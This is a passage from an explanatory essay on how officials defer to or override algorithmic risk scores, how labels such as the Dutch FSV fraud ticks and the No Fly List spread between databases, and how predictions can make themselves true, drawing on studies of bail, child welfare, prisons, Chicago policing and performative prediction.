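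### Who has to give reasons

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to suggest which case an immigration caseworker should take next and what action to consider. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on training manuals for the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation about returning someone to another country has to explain why in writing, but can accept one by clicking a button, with no explanation. Privacy International fears that officials will rubber-stamp the recommendations because accepting them is so much easier. The Home Office says that IPIC is a rules-based tool for organising work, and that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its individual merits.

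The reply describes what caseworkers are supposed to do, and many may do it. But rejecting a label takes more effort than accepting it, so a caseworker with doubts and a long queue has a reason to keep those doubts private. A manager who uses the records to check caseworkers' judgment will also find reasons for every rejection but none for the acceptances, including the wrong ones.

There is still a case for requiring officials to explain overrides in writing, because overrides can also be unfair. Cheng and Chouldechova cite a Kentucky study that found judges departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants with moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Written reasons give a reviewer some chance of noticing this. Requiring a line of explanation whether officials accept or override the label would keep this advantage and remove the incentive to accept, though it would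 take more time.

Requiring officials to justify overriding a label doesn't always make them follow it. In Allegheny County, supervisors had to document why they were overriding a mandatory flag, and they still did it often. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors screened out 21% of the children with such a flag. The glitch study, which covers a shorter period and counts cases differently, implies a rate of about a third. Polish counsellors, who faced a similar requirement, openly corrected fewer than 4% of profiles.

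### Blame, time and experience

Fear of blame can lead an official to follow the label or overrule it. A judge who releases a defendant may end up in the news if that person commits a crime, but hardly anyone notices when a judge jails someone harmless. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges often reject advice to be lenient because of this imbalance and because most state judges have to win elections or reappointment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The tool was no more accurate in those weeks, but ignoring it was riskier for the judges. After the vote, they went back to following the advice at their usual rate.

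A recommendation can also protect an official who wants to be lenient. Kentucky already used risk scores when it added explicit recommendations for some cases but not others. As the Minneapolis Fed explains, this let the economist Alex Albright separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that advice to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a mistake harms a judge less if the official recommendation was to release. This is compatible with the high rate of overrides, since advice can change decisions in close cases without affecting a judge's other decisions.

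In child protection, the serious mistake is to leave a child in danger, and both decisions that changed in Douglas County moved toward more intervention. The incentives are less clear in Spain. Susana Pavlou, who co-authored a European Union report on VioGén, says the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of assessing the victim's situation. An officer who keeps a low grade can blame the software if something goes wrong, while one who raises it has to protect the woman with a limited staff.

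The time officials have also affects whether they follow the label. In Seville about 20 new cases of violence against women arrive each day, and in some parts of Spain one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Allegheny's staff spent 25 to 35 minutes on a typical call and its report. In Douglas County, teams of several people spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. These places differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much, but it is consistent with laboratory research.

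That research distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who review this work, report that time pressure and complex tasks can make both more likely, and that having to answer for a decision can reduce them. Much of the evidence comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. When people forecast behaviour, researchers more often find the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, in which people stop trusting a tool after they see it make mistakes. Risk scores are forecasts, which may be one reason judges and caseworkers defer to them less than the cockpit studies would suggest.

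Experience makes less difference than one might expect. Cheng and Chouldechova compared Allegheny staff who had done the job before the tool arrived with staff who started later. Among similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points with the experienced staff and 1.1 with the newer staff. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points with the experienced staff and 21 with the newer staff. But the newer staff were not clearly worse at catching wrong scores. The gap might grow once nobody in the office remembers working without the tool.

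The Colorado transcripts show that a label's influence also depends on how extreme the score is. Teams may reconsider because of a 20 but are unlikely to because of a 12. So even within one office, a label may have much authority over the few people at the top of the scale and very little over everyone in the middle. Most tools report a single overall rate of agreement, which hides this difference.

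### Do people improve on the tool?

Officials can be wrong to overrule a tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random choices. These judges, at least, would have made more accurate decisions if they had deferred to the algorithm a little more.

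The evidence from child protection is more favourable to the humans. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues calculated that if the tool in Allegheny County had decided alone, screening in every child with a score of 15 or more, it would have sent investigators to 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children. The staff, who could see the scores, screened in about 62% and 53%, which cut the gap from 20 points to 9. The size of the reduction depends on the cut-off, but the staff's decisions showed a smaller gap at every cut-off the researchers tried from 10 upwards. The tool was still better at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, but the staff said in interviews that they were trying to judge other things, such as whether the child was safe now.

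*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the most informative test so far, because it measured what happened to the children. In a trial of 4,681 cases in another county, teams of about five child protection workers could consult a risk score for a random set of the families reported to them. The score ran from 1 to 20 and used past records that the workers could already look up. They were free to ignore it, and they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

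Hospital records showed 21% fewer admissions for injury among children when the teams handling their cases had access to the score. The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the family's history already summed up in the score, the teams paid more attention to what it left out, such as who was living in the home and what had recently changed.

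Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the hospital result, since no group of families had their cases decided by the tool alone. The findings on race are also tentative, because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Workers who had the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, who had previously been investigated far more often than similar children.

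This result differs from the one in Douglas County, where a similar tool changed almost nothing, but the two studies measured different things. Eiermann and colleagues counted decisions that a team visibly reversed after seeing the score, so their count would miss any effect on what people talked about. The Douglas County teams also saw the score only after they had made up their minds, which protects against deference but may have reduced the tool's benefit.

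### Rules that require a human

Many laws deal with the danger of automation by requiring a person to review the output. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which Sanz Gallardo says include tools used in justice and policing. Hospitals and welfare offices that adopt AI-written notes usually rely on the same safeguard.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, criticizes this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 such policies and argues that the evidence does not support their assumption that people can reliably spot a tool's mistakes. The policies may do harm by making it easier to adopt a faulty tool and leaving a front-line worker to take the blame when it fails. Green proposes that before an agency introduces a tool, it should have to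 show that using one is appropriate at all and that the proposed human oversight works in practice, and the public should have a chance to review the evidence.

The Allegheny County and hospital results show that people can sometimes do what these rules expect of them. In both places, people had information the tool lacked, some time to use it, and real freedom to disagree. These results weaken Green's general pessimism but support the proposal. A rule that only requires human involvement doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, and an agency has to test to find out whether they hold.

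Spain has not allowed such a test. In 2018 the Interior Ministry did not take up Eticas's offer of a free, confidential audit of VioGén. Eticas then audited the system from outside, using public data and interviews with survivors of abuse. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the findings because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data.

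## How does a label spread from one file to the next?

Staff in Allegheny County could catch a wrong score because they had heard the call behind it and could open the family's records. An official in another office who later sees the score hasn't heard the call and may not have access to those records. Offices often pass on a label without a record of where it came from, so the next office can mistake a guess for a finding. If the first office later finds that the guess was wrong, it may correct its own file but not the copies.

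### One flag in four databases

Suppose a man claims unusually high medical costs on his tax return. A program at the tax office selects the return for a check, because 40% of returns with costs like his contain a mistake. An employee copies the result into a national fraud register. When the man applies for help with his rent, the city's welfare office asks the tax office about him, and a housing association later asks the welfare office.

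| Database | Entry about the man | Lost in the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office case file | Selected by program for high medical costs; 40% of such returns contain a mistake; not yet checked | Nothing |
| National fraud register | Possible fraud, income tax | The reason, the 40%, and the fact that nobody has checked |
| Welfare office | Known to the tax office for fraud | The word "possible" |
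| Housing association | Fraud: yes (source: welfare office) | The tax office's part in it |

A fraud label can spread from one file to the next without anyone lying, because the forms have a field for fraud but none for the chance that a program was wrong.

A month later an inspector looks at the man's receipts, finds them in order and deletes the note in the case file. The other three entries remain. If the man learns about the fraud register and gets his entry there deleted too, the welfare office and the housing association still have theirs. If the housing association checks before it turns him down, it will ask the welfare office, which will confirm the entry.

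Copies can also start to look like evidence for one another. If the welfare office reports its suspicion back to the tax office, an employee there will find entries on the man from two agencies, which is more convincing than an entry from one. Both entries come from the same program, but neither office can see that any more. A clerk's typing mistake or an error in an AI-written care record can spread in the same way.

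### The Dutch fraud register

The Dutch tax office kept a register called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* ("fraud signalling facility"), or FSV, from November 2013 to February 2020. After journalists revealed the register, the Dutch Data Protection Authority (2021) obtained a copy and published its findings in *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)*. The copy held 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people, about 1,800 of whom were children when the tax office added them.

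Some of these people had committed fraud. Others were in the register because a selection rule had picked out their tax return for an unusual deduction, such as medical or study costs, or because of an anonymous tip. An employee told the investigators that staff disbelieved nine in ten tips of the "my neighbour has a big car" kind, but recorded them anyway. If a city asked the tax office about the income of someone on welfare, that request could also become an entry. The Authority estimates that about 1,500 people were listed as victims of fraud.

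The entry form for suspicious returns and claims had a box for "fraud". Until early 2018, staff uploaded in bulk the returns that the selection rules had picked out, with the box already ticked. One employee said that inspectors had to correct about 80% of these returns, and that colleagues assumed nobody would do anything with the tick. If that figure is right, about one in five people marked as fraud this way had filed a return that needed no correction, and an unknown number of the others had made an honest mistake.

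The tax office also kept no usable record of where about 100,000 entries had come from when it moved them into FSV from older systems. Many newer entries gave the source as "other". The departments for individual taxpayers and small businesses generally did not record what their investigations found, so a suspicion stayed in the register after an inspector had cleared the person. When an employee added an entry about someone, the software showed how many entries that person already had. According to an internal assessment, it did this because one tip counts for nothing, but two can be a reason to investigate.

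Until May 2019, more than 5,000 employees had access to FSV. Clerks at the counter could see whether a person was in it but not why, so they could not tell a fraudster from a fraud victim.

### Where the tick did its damage

The bulk uploads also set a second tick, "1x1", which signalled possible fraud to the department that collects debts. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2022) acknowledged that the collectors could take it for proven fraud. They very probably refused people with the tick a debt settlement, a payment plan or the cancellation of a tax debt. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), the junior finance minister said the tax office had wrongly rejected up to 15,000 debt restructuring requests.

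The ministry's letter also summarises a study by the consultancy PwC of people whom the department for individual taxpayers had entered. PwC found that this department documented its investigations carefully and that FSV seemed to play no part in its conclusions about tax returns. The largest effects came once an entry left the department that had made it. This is unusually direct evidence of what lost provenance does, because the tick was the same in both places. Staff who knew that the software had set it by default could disregard it, while the debt collectors had no way of knowing. (The department did do some harm of its own. About 6% of the entries concerned people whom it kept under close supervision for longer than its rules allowed.)

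Entries also left the tax office. PwC's *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022), a report on data sharing with outside parties, found 536 disclosures in a search of about 300,000 emails from 18 shared mailboxes. About 90% went to public bodies, including municipalities, criminal justice agencies and the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and state pensions. Health insurers were among the private recipients.

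These disclosures concerned just over 12,000 people, but 11,211 of them were on long lists in four emails that went to contractors or to an employee's private address, not to offices that decide about people. The other 532 disclosures concerned 851 people. However, PwC identified about 125 more mailboxes that it had not searched, and concluded that the sharing was actually much more extensive.

### The fine and the benefits scandal

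In April 2022 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax office €3.7 million, a record at the time (AP, 2022). *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, breaks the fine down by six violations. The largest part, €1 million, was for running the register without a legal basis. Another €750,000 was for incorrect and outdated information, and €250,000 was for keeping entries far too long.

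FSV overlaps with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal but is a separate affair. In the scandal, the tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. The government resigned over it in January 2021, according to AP's *Dutch watchdog slams tax office fraud list as privacy breach* (2021). The tax office received a separate fine of €2.75 million for discriminatory practices in that case.

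The FSV register was directly connected to the benefits scandal, because in 2013 the tax office used it to supply the first data for a model that rated benefit claims by risk. Some of the parents were also in the register. But only 10% of its entries concerned benefits, and NL Times' *Thousands left in financial uncertainty by Tax office's black list* reports that victims of the scandal were "only a fraction" of the people in the register. It also reports that the tax office had entered more than 9,000 people over suspected benefit fraud and removed only 21 of them after an investigation.

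### One form and many watchlists

Some of FSV's entries began with software, but in Rahinah Ibrahim's case a person made the error and linked databases spread it. Ibrahim, a Malaysian citizen, was a doctoral student in construction engineering at Stanford in 2004 when FBI agent Kevin Kelley nominated her for several terrorist watchlists. According to Courthouse News, the government has never publicly given its reasons.

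The nomination form listed the watchlists and asked the agent to tick those on which the person should *not* appear, a design that Just Security, a law and policy site, describes as rather odd. Kelley instead ticked the lists he wanted Ibrahim on. He did not intend to put her on the No Fly List, so he left that box empty, which placed her on the list.

In January 2005, Ibrahim could not board a flight from San Francisco because she had mistakenly been placed on the No Fly List. The list is part of a central database of known and suspected terrorists that also feeds other government lists. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* recounts how the error spread from there to other agencies' databases and led to the loss of her visa. An official who revokes a visa because of a watchlist sees the listing but not the form used to create it.

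Ibrahim sued in 2006, and the government resisted her requests for information throughout the case. Techdirt's *Court Says FBI Agent's Wrong Checkmark Put Woman On No Fly List* (2014) reports that Kelley discovered his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him under oath, a few months before the judge's ruling. He could have corrected the form quickly in 2004 if anybody had shown him the result. The case went to trial in December 2013, and the government conceded that she had never been a threat to national security.

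### Criminal records for sale

American employers who run background checks often rely on copies too. Courts and police create criminal records, and private companies collect and resell them. In *The problem with criminal records*, Lageson and Stewart (2024) compared the official state records of 101 people in New Jersey with two private checks on each person, one from a company regulated by federal law and one from an unregulated "people search" provider. They also interviewed the participants.

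The regulated check showed at least one false positive (a charge not in the person's state record) for 60% of participants, and the unregulated check did for 50%. About 90% had at least one false negative, a real charge that the private check left out. An applicant can therefore lose a job because of someone else's conviction, and an employer can miss a real one.

These figures count people with at least one error, so they don't measure the share of entries that were wrong. A company also has more chances to make a mistake about somebody with twenty charges than about somebody with one. A sample of 101 people from one state is too small for a national estimate, or for a firm conclusion that regulated checks are worse than unregulated ones, but errors this common are unlikely to be only bad luck.

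One cause is how companies match records to people. HR Dive, a trade publication, quotes Stewart as saying that companies rely on names and birth dates rather than unique identifiers such as fingerprints. If 10,000 people share a common name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, around 37% of them will share an exact birth date with someone else in the group.

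Other errors come from copying only part of a record. Some entries leave out how a case ended, so an arrest that led to no conviction still looks like a crime. The Appeal reports that background check companies often include records that a court has expunged, meaning officially erased. The companies continue to sell their copies after the court deletes the originals.

### From benefit checks to voter rolls

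A correct record can also become misleading when another office uses it years later for a different purpose. Car insurers and employers found new uses for credit records, and since 2025 the US government has done the same with immigration records. The Department of Homeland Security's SAVE system originally served mainly to keep noncitizens from receiving federal benefits they weren't entitled to. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the Trump administration turned it into a national tool for looking up citizenship, so that states could search their voter rolls for noncitizens. The new version draws on Social Security data, which is a new use of that data, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025).

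Suppose a woman moves to the United States in 2005 and gets a Social Security number as a permanent resident. Her file notes that she is not a citizen. In 2015 she becomes a citizen and registers to vote, but nobody updates the Social Security file. In 2025 her state runs its voter roll through SAVE, which flags her as a potential noncitizen. The 2005 entry was correct when it was made, but it was never meant to show whether she could vote twenty years later.

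By May 2026, states had run at least 67 million voter registrations through the system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It flagged tens of thousands of them as belonging to potential noncitizens or dead people. Some states give a flagged voter a month to prove eligibility, and others suspend the registration immediately.

In Missouri, state officials told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had tried to confirm the flags. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that hundreds of those flags were wrong. In Texas, where Votebeat reported 2,724 flagged voters, the two newsrooms found at least 87 mistakes across 29 counties, counting only the cases reporters could find. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports that an examination of the system found that 22% of the people flagged were citizens.

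Official accuracy figures look much better. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department's staff verified records correctly in 98% of manual reviews in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and that the department has lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The two sets of figures measure different things, and even a very accurate check can produce many false flags when the people it is meant to find are rare. In an invented example, a state has a million registered voters, 400 of whom are not citizens. The check flags all 400, but it also wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000, or about 100 people. Although it classifies 99.99% of citizens correctly, 20% of its flags are wrong.

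Most of the flags in this example are right, so a flag would be a good reason to write to a voter, but a poor one to suspend the registration before asking. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court allowed use of the system to resume in September 2026.

### The case for sharing

Offices share labels because people can die when a warning stays in one office. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the September 11 hijackers, held a US visa, but he was not on a watchlist until August 2001, when he was already in the country. The central database that later spread the mistake about Ibrahim was partly a response to such failures. The score in the child protection trial that reduced injuries also combined a family's past records.

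FSV had a reasonable purpose too. An administrator who helped develop it told the Data Protection Authority that it was practically the only system that worked across the whole country. An employee in Rotterdam could see that a colleague in Groningen had already come across the same person. After the tax office switched FSV off, tips that would have gone into it piled up without anyone acting on them while the office waited for approval of a new system. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that some of these tips concerned millions of euros.

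But the argument supports sharing warnings that the receiving office can assess. A tick without a reason doesn't help an investigator much. According to a 2019 internal note to the junior finance minister, the tax office could hardly tell how many of its fraud reports led to anything. The missing charges in Lageson and Stewart's sample suggest that careless copying loses genuine warnings as well as spreading false ones.

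### How a correction can reach the copies

The most reliable technical solution is for the receiving office to store a link to the original entry instead of a copy, and to look it up again each time it makes a decision. In the tax example, the housing association would have checked the tax office's case file and found that the note about the man was gone. The drawbacks are that an error at the source immediately affects everyone who looks it up, and that the source office can see who is asking about whom. But a single correction then fixes everything except decisions officials have already made.

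If an office does need its own copy, the copy can record who made the label, when, by what method, and whether anyone has checked it. It can also have an expiry date, though somebody has to enforce that date. The tax office deleted 52% of FSV's entries for being too old, but only on the day it shut the system down. A shared identifier also helps match a correction to the right person. Stewart suggests in *Study shows background checks don't always check out* (2024) that it may be better to run background checks through the state or the FBI, or by other methods that use biometric data.

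The law can require the source to contact the offices that received its data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. American law leaves more of the work to the individual, who can get an error removed from a credit or background report and then ask the company to notify employers who received the report in the previous two years. In Ibrahim's case, the judge ordered the government to trace the 2004 mistake through its watchlists and remove each reference to it or mark the reference as wrong.

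All of these duties depend on a list of who received what. The Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* notes that the Department of Homeland Security sent corrections to five states after SAVE misidentified citizens there. The department could at least do this because it knew which states had queried SAVE. FSV kept no log of who viewed, changed or exported its entries, so PwC had to reconstruct the sharing from old emails.

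At parliament's request, the Dutch tax office then wrote to people to explain why they had been in the register and whether anyone outside had received their data. According to an evaluation by the Dutch Tax Administration, this work ran from March 2021 to March 2023, and by the end FSV had been out of use for three years.

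## Can a label make itself true?

An office can correct a label only if somebody notices that it is wrong. This is harder when the label is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that helps to cause the outcome it predicts or the record of that outcome, because the file then makes the label look right.

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of the same name. In his example of a bank run, depositors wrongly believe that the bank is insolvent, so they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes testing such cases by asking whether the outcome would have changed if only the belief had been different. If so, the belief helped to cause the outcome. Biggs adds that the people involved must misunderstand what happened, as the depositors do when they conclude that they were right to worry.

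Suppose a lender labels a borrower high risk. It may charge her more than she can afford, so she falls behind. She may decide she is hopeless with money and stop trying to pay on time. Or the lender may check her account every week instead of once a year, and record late payments it would have missed for other customers. Her file looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ, since a cheaper loan would not help if the only problem were that the lender watched her more closely.

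### When the label changes a person's situation

Suppose a borrower needs $10,000 for three years and can spare $350 a month. At 10% interest she would owe about $323 a month and repay the loan, but if the lender labels her high-risk and charges 25%, she would owe about $398 a month and default. The lender may need the higher rate to cover its losses on risky borrowers, so the label can cause the default it predicts without anyone acting unreasonably.

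Some of the best evidence comes from prisons. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons gives new prisoners a score that predicts misconduct, and cut-offs on the score largely determine how secure a prison they go to. *Does Prison Harden Inmates?* (Chen and Shapiro, 2006) used a sample of 948 people released in early 1987 to compare those just on either side of a cut-off. A score of 7 instead of 6 usually meant a low-security prison instead of a minimum-security one, with less freedom and more serious injuries. Scoring 7 also roughly doubled the rate of rearrest over the three years after release.

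That estimate is shaky because the increase fell to about 50% when Chen and Shapiro adjusted for education, earlier convictions and other background facts, and they could no longer rule out zero effect. However, they found no such jump among prisoners in medical facilities, who had scores but did not live in the corresponding conditions.

*Unintended Consequences* (Gaes and Camp, 2009) reports what was then the only experiment to randomly assign prisoners to security levels and follow them after release. All the prisoners had scores that called for Level III, but some went to Level I. Those who went to Level III were more likely to return to prison.

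The score is meant to predict misconduct inside prison, and studies of that outcome disagree. Gwinn, Harer and Langan (2025), in *Effects of Prison Security Level on the Violent Misconduct*, found that first-time federal prisoners committed more violent misconduct if they were placed in medium instead of low security, or in high instead of medium. They call this an "inflator effect". It is close to a pure case of a label making itself true, because people who were predicted to cause trouble were sent to places where they caused more of it.

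California's records suggest the opposite. Tahamont (2019), in *The Effect of Facility Security Classification on Serious Rules Violation Reports*, studied about 60,000 prisoners and found that those in Level II were about 11 percentage points more likely to get a written report than similar prisoners in the stricter Level III. Nearly all of the difference came from minor offences such as gambling. Level III may have prevented some of these offences, or its guards may have been less likely to report them, and Tahamont's data cannot separate the two explanations. The federal result may be a more reliable measure of behaviour, since guards have less discretion to overlook violence than gambling.

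### When the label changes the person

In Ian Hacking's looping effect, people change to fit their category, and those changes can then alter the category itself. Hacking's example in *Kinds of People* (2006) is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, and some psychiatrists began diagnosing the condition. Their patients at first had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the new symptoms to the standard description, and therapists encouraged patients to produce more personalities.

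Hacking thought that, besides a name, the diagnosis needed patients, experts who treated it, institutions such as clinics and television talk shows, and a body of supposed knowledge about its causes. Most risk grades have much less of this support. A patient might discuss her diagnosis with a therapist for years, whereas some unemployed Poles did not know they had a profile. Borrowers do watch their credit scores, but someone who sees a 610 may well start paying bills on time, which is the opposite of what the score predicts.

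Labelling theorists in criminology, notably Howard Becker, make a related argument about people whom the police and courts treat as offenders. Employers turn such a person away, old friends keep their distance, and he may come to think of himself as a criminal and behave like one. The argument combines a change in his situation with a change in how he sees himself. The prison studies can't separate the two either, because a prisoner in a stricter prison lives among more dangerous people and also knows which level the authorities chose for him.

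Researchers can isolate the effect of a belief by assigning labels at random. Biggs describes a well-known design from the 1960s in which researchers pick a few pupils by lot and convince the teacher that these pupils have unusual promise. If the chosen pupils do better than their classmates by the end of the year, the teacher's belief must be the reason. After the press reported the first findings, teachers in later studies may have been suspicious of psychologists who arrived with a list of gifted children. Biggs therefore treats these experimental results as a minimum estimate of the effect.

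*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people adapt to a machine's prediction about them. Participants made the same kind of choice in five rounds, and after each round they saw what an AI had predicted and whether it was right. The predictions followed a fixed policy that never learned anything about the participants, but their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their choices. An observer could easily have concluded that the AI was improving. The experiment shows that people can make an arbitrary prediction more accurate without meaning to, though a short task with small stakes reveals little about whether a "high risk" label could lead someone to commit a crime.

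### When only the record changes

Records can also come to support a label even when nobody's behavior changes. Suppose a welfare office deals with two groups of 1,000 people each, and 10% of each group commit fraud. The office investigates 60% of group A and 20% of group B, chosen at random within each group, and catches every fraud among the people it investigates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
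| People who commit fraud | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| People investigated | 600 | 200 |
| Frauds on record | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |

A model trained on these records will rate people in group A as three times as likely to commit fraud. If the office then divides next year's 800 investigations in proportion to the recorded frauds, it will again investigate 600 people in group A and 200 in group B, and record 60 frauds and 20, so the false difference can last indefinitely. If the office reacts more strongly and investigates 700 people in group A and 100 in group B, the records will show 70 frauds and 10, a sevenfold difference.

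The office could discover the mistake by dividing the number of frauds it found by the number of investigations, which gives 10% for both groups. But it would need records of the people it cleared, and much of the Dutch tax office did not keep them. This also works only because the office chose people at random. If it had investigated only the most suspicious people in group B, that group's rate would look too high. A small number of checks on people chosen at random from the whole population would avoid the problem.

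Biggs would not call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since nobody in group A has changed. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. Chen and Shapiro cite a randomised study in which closer supervision after release raised the rate of return to prison by about 8 percentage points. Supervisors who visit and test for drugs more often will catch more violations, even if people commit no more of them. The Colorado child welfare tool had a related weakness, because it predicted removals from home that the agency itself helps bring about.

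### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people it considered at very high risk of gun violence. The model behind the list predicted who would be killed, not who would shoot, based on whom the police had arrested together over the previous five years. A person's score rose with each link to someone who was later killed in a homicide. Two people were linked if the police had arrested them together or had arrested each of them with the same third person.

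Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. They could not assign people to the list at random, but headquarters staff had left out some people whose scores were as high as those of people on it. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrests and earlier contact with the police. They then compared this weighted group with the listed people over a year.

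The study did not find that the list protected anyone. Listed people were about as likely as the comparison group to be shot or killed, and the city's homicide rate was already falling before the pilot began. Only 3 of the year's 405 homicide victims had been on the list. However, listed people were 39% more likely to have a recorded interaction with the police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The last figure is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, and its standard error implies a range of about 1.2 to 6.7.

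Saunders and colleagues doubt that being on the list drove people to violence. They found no sign of a surge in shootings, and extra contact with the police did not explain the arrests. The department told them that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. The date of the shooting was known in only five of the nine cases, and in one of those the shooting happened before the list came out, so the list cannot have caused it.

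The list therefore probably changed which shootings the police solved, and so whose names entered the records. Saunders and colleagues point out that this may have served justice, if the people arrested were guilty. But the police had used a list of likely victims as a list of suspects, and later data would make the people on it look more dangerous than equally violent people who were not on it. The model's developers reported that a later version correctly predicted involvement in gun violence for 29% of its top 400 subjects over 18 months. If "involvement" includes arrests, officers who searched the list for suspects may have raised that figure.

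The pilot was a weak test of what such a label could do, because commanders got almost no instructions and more than two-thirds of the district presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings never mentioned the list. According to Fortune (2016), Hollywood blamed the failure more on how the police carried out the programme than on the idea of predictive policing. The department later decommissioned the list.

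### Models that are right about data they helped to produce

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes such feedback mathematically. Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but here they depend on the model in use. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the mix of people and outcomes that results when officials act on that model. Z is one case drawn from this mix, ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on that case, and E is the average over all cases. Perdomo and colleagues define two solutions:

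- **Performatively optimal:** θₒ is the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).
- **Performatively stable:** θₛ is the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ).

The optimal model is the one with the smallest average error when every possible model is judged on the data it would itself produce. A stable model only needs to have the smallest average error of any model on the data that it has produced, so retraining it on those data gives the same model again. Another model might still have produced different data and made smaller errors on them.

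Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same formula can be applied to loans, using invented numbers. Half of a lender's borrowers are type A, and 70% of them would miss a payment on ordinary terms. The other half are type B, and 30% of them would. A forecast above 50% makes the loan more expensive, and one below 50% makes it cheaper. For every 10 points the forecast is above or below 50%, the actual rate of missed payments moves 2 points in the same direction.

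A model trained on the old records forecasts 70% for type A, but the more expensive loans push the actual rate to 74%. The lender retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the actual rate both settle at 75%.

| Model | Forecast for type A | Actual rate for type A | Average squared error, all borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
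| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right for the borrowers it has affected. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but its average error is smaller because it pushes people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the size of the errors. Type A borrowers would do better with a lender that ignored both models and offered everyone ordinary terms, because only 70% of them would then miss a payment.

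Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down like this if the error measure is well behaved and people's outcomes do not react too strongly to changes in the model. If these conditions fail, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable when the data it produces cannot show that another model would be better. The fraud records in the earlier example similarly cannot show that the office should use a different model. The paper also links stability to multicalibration, which roughly means that forecasts match outcomes on average within many overlapping groups. A model that is multicalibrated on the data it produces is also stable for standard error measures. So even a model that passes a demanding accuracy check in every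 group may have helped to cause the outcomes it predicts.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when a model affects the people in its training data differently from everyone else. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them, so the model looks accurate until its makers apply it more widely. They prove limits on how large the resulting errors can be. They also find that the more a model changes the world, the less its makers can learn about the world from the data.

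*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that this whole line of research treats feedback as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium, and argues that institutions should instead keep re-examining their models. The objection has some force, because an office that has reached a stable point will find no reason in its own data to review its model. But the mathematics helps explain why a review needs outside evidence, such as random checks or a group of people whom the office treats without regard to their scores.

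### When a warning prevents what it predicts

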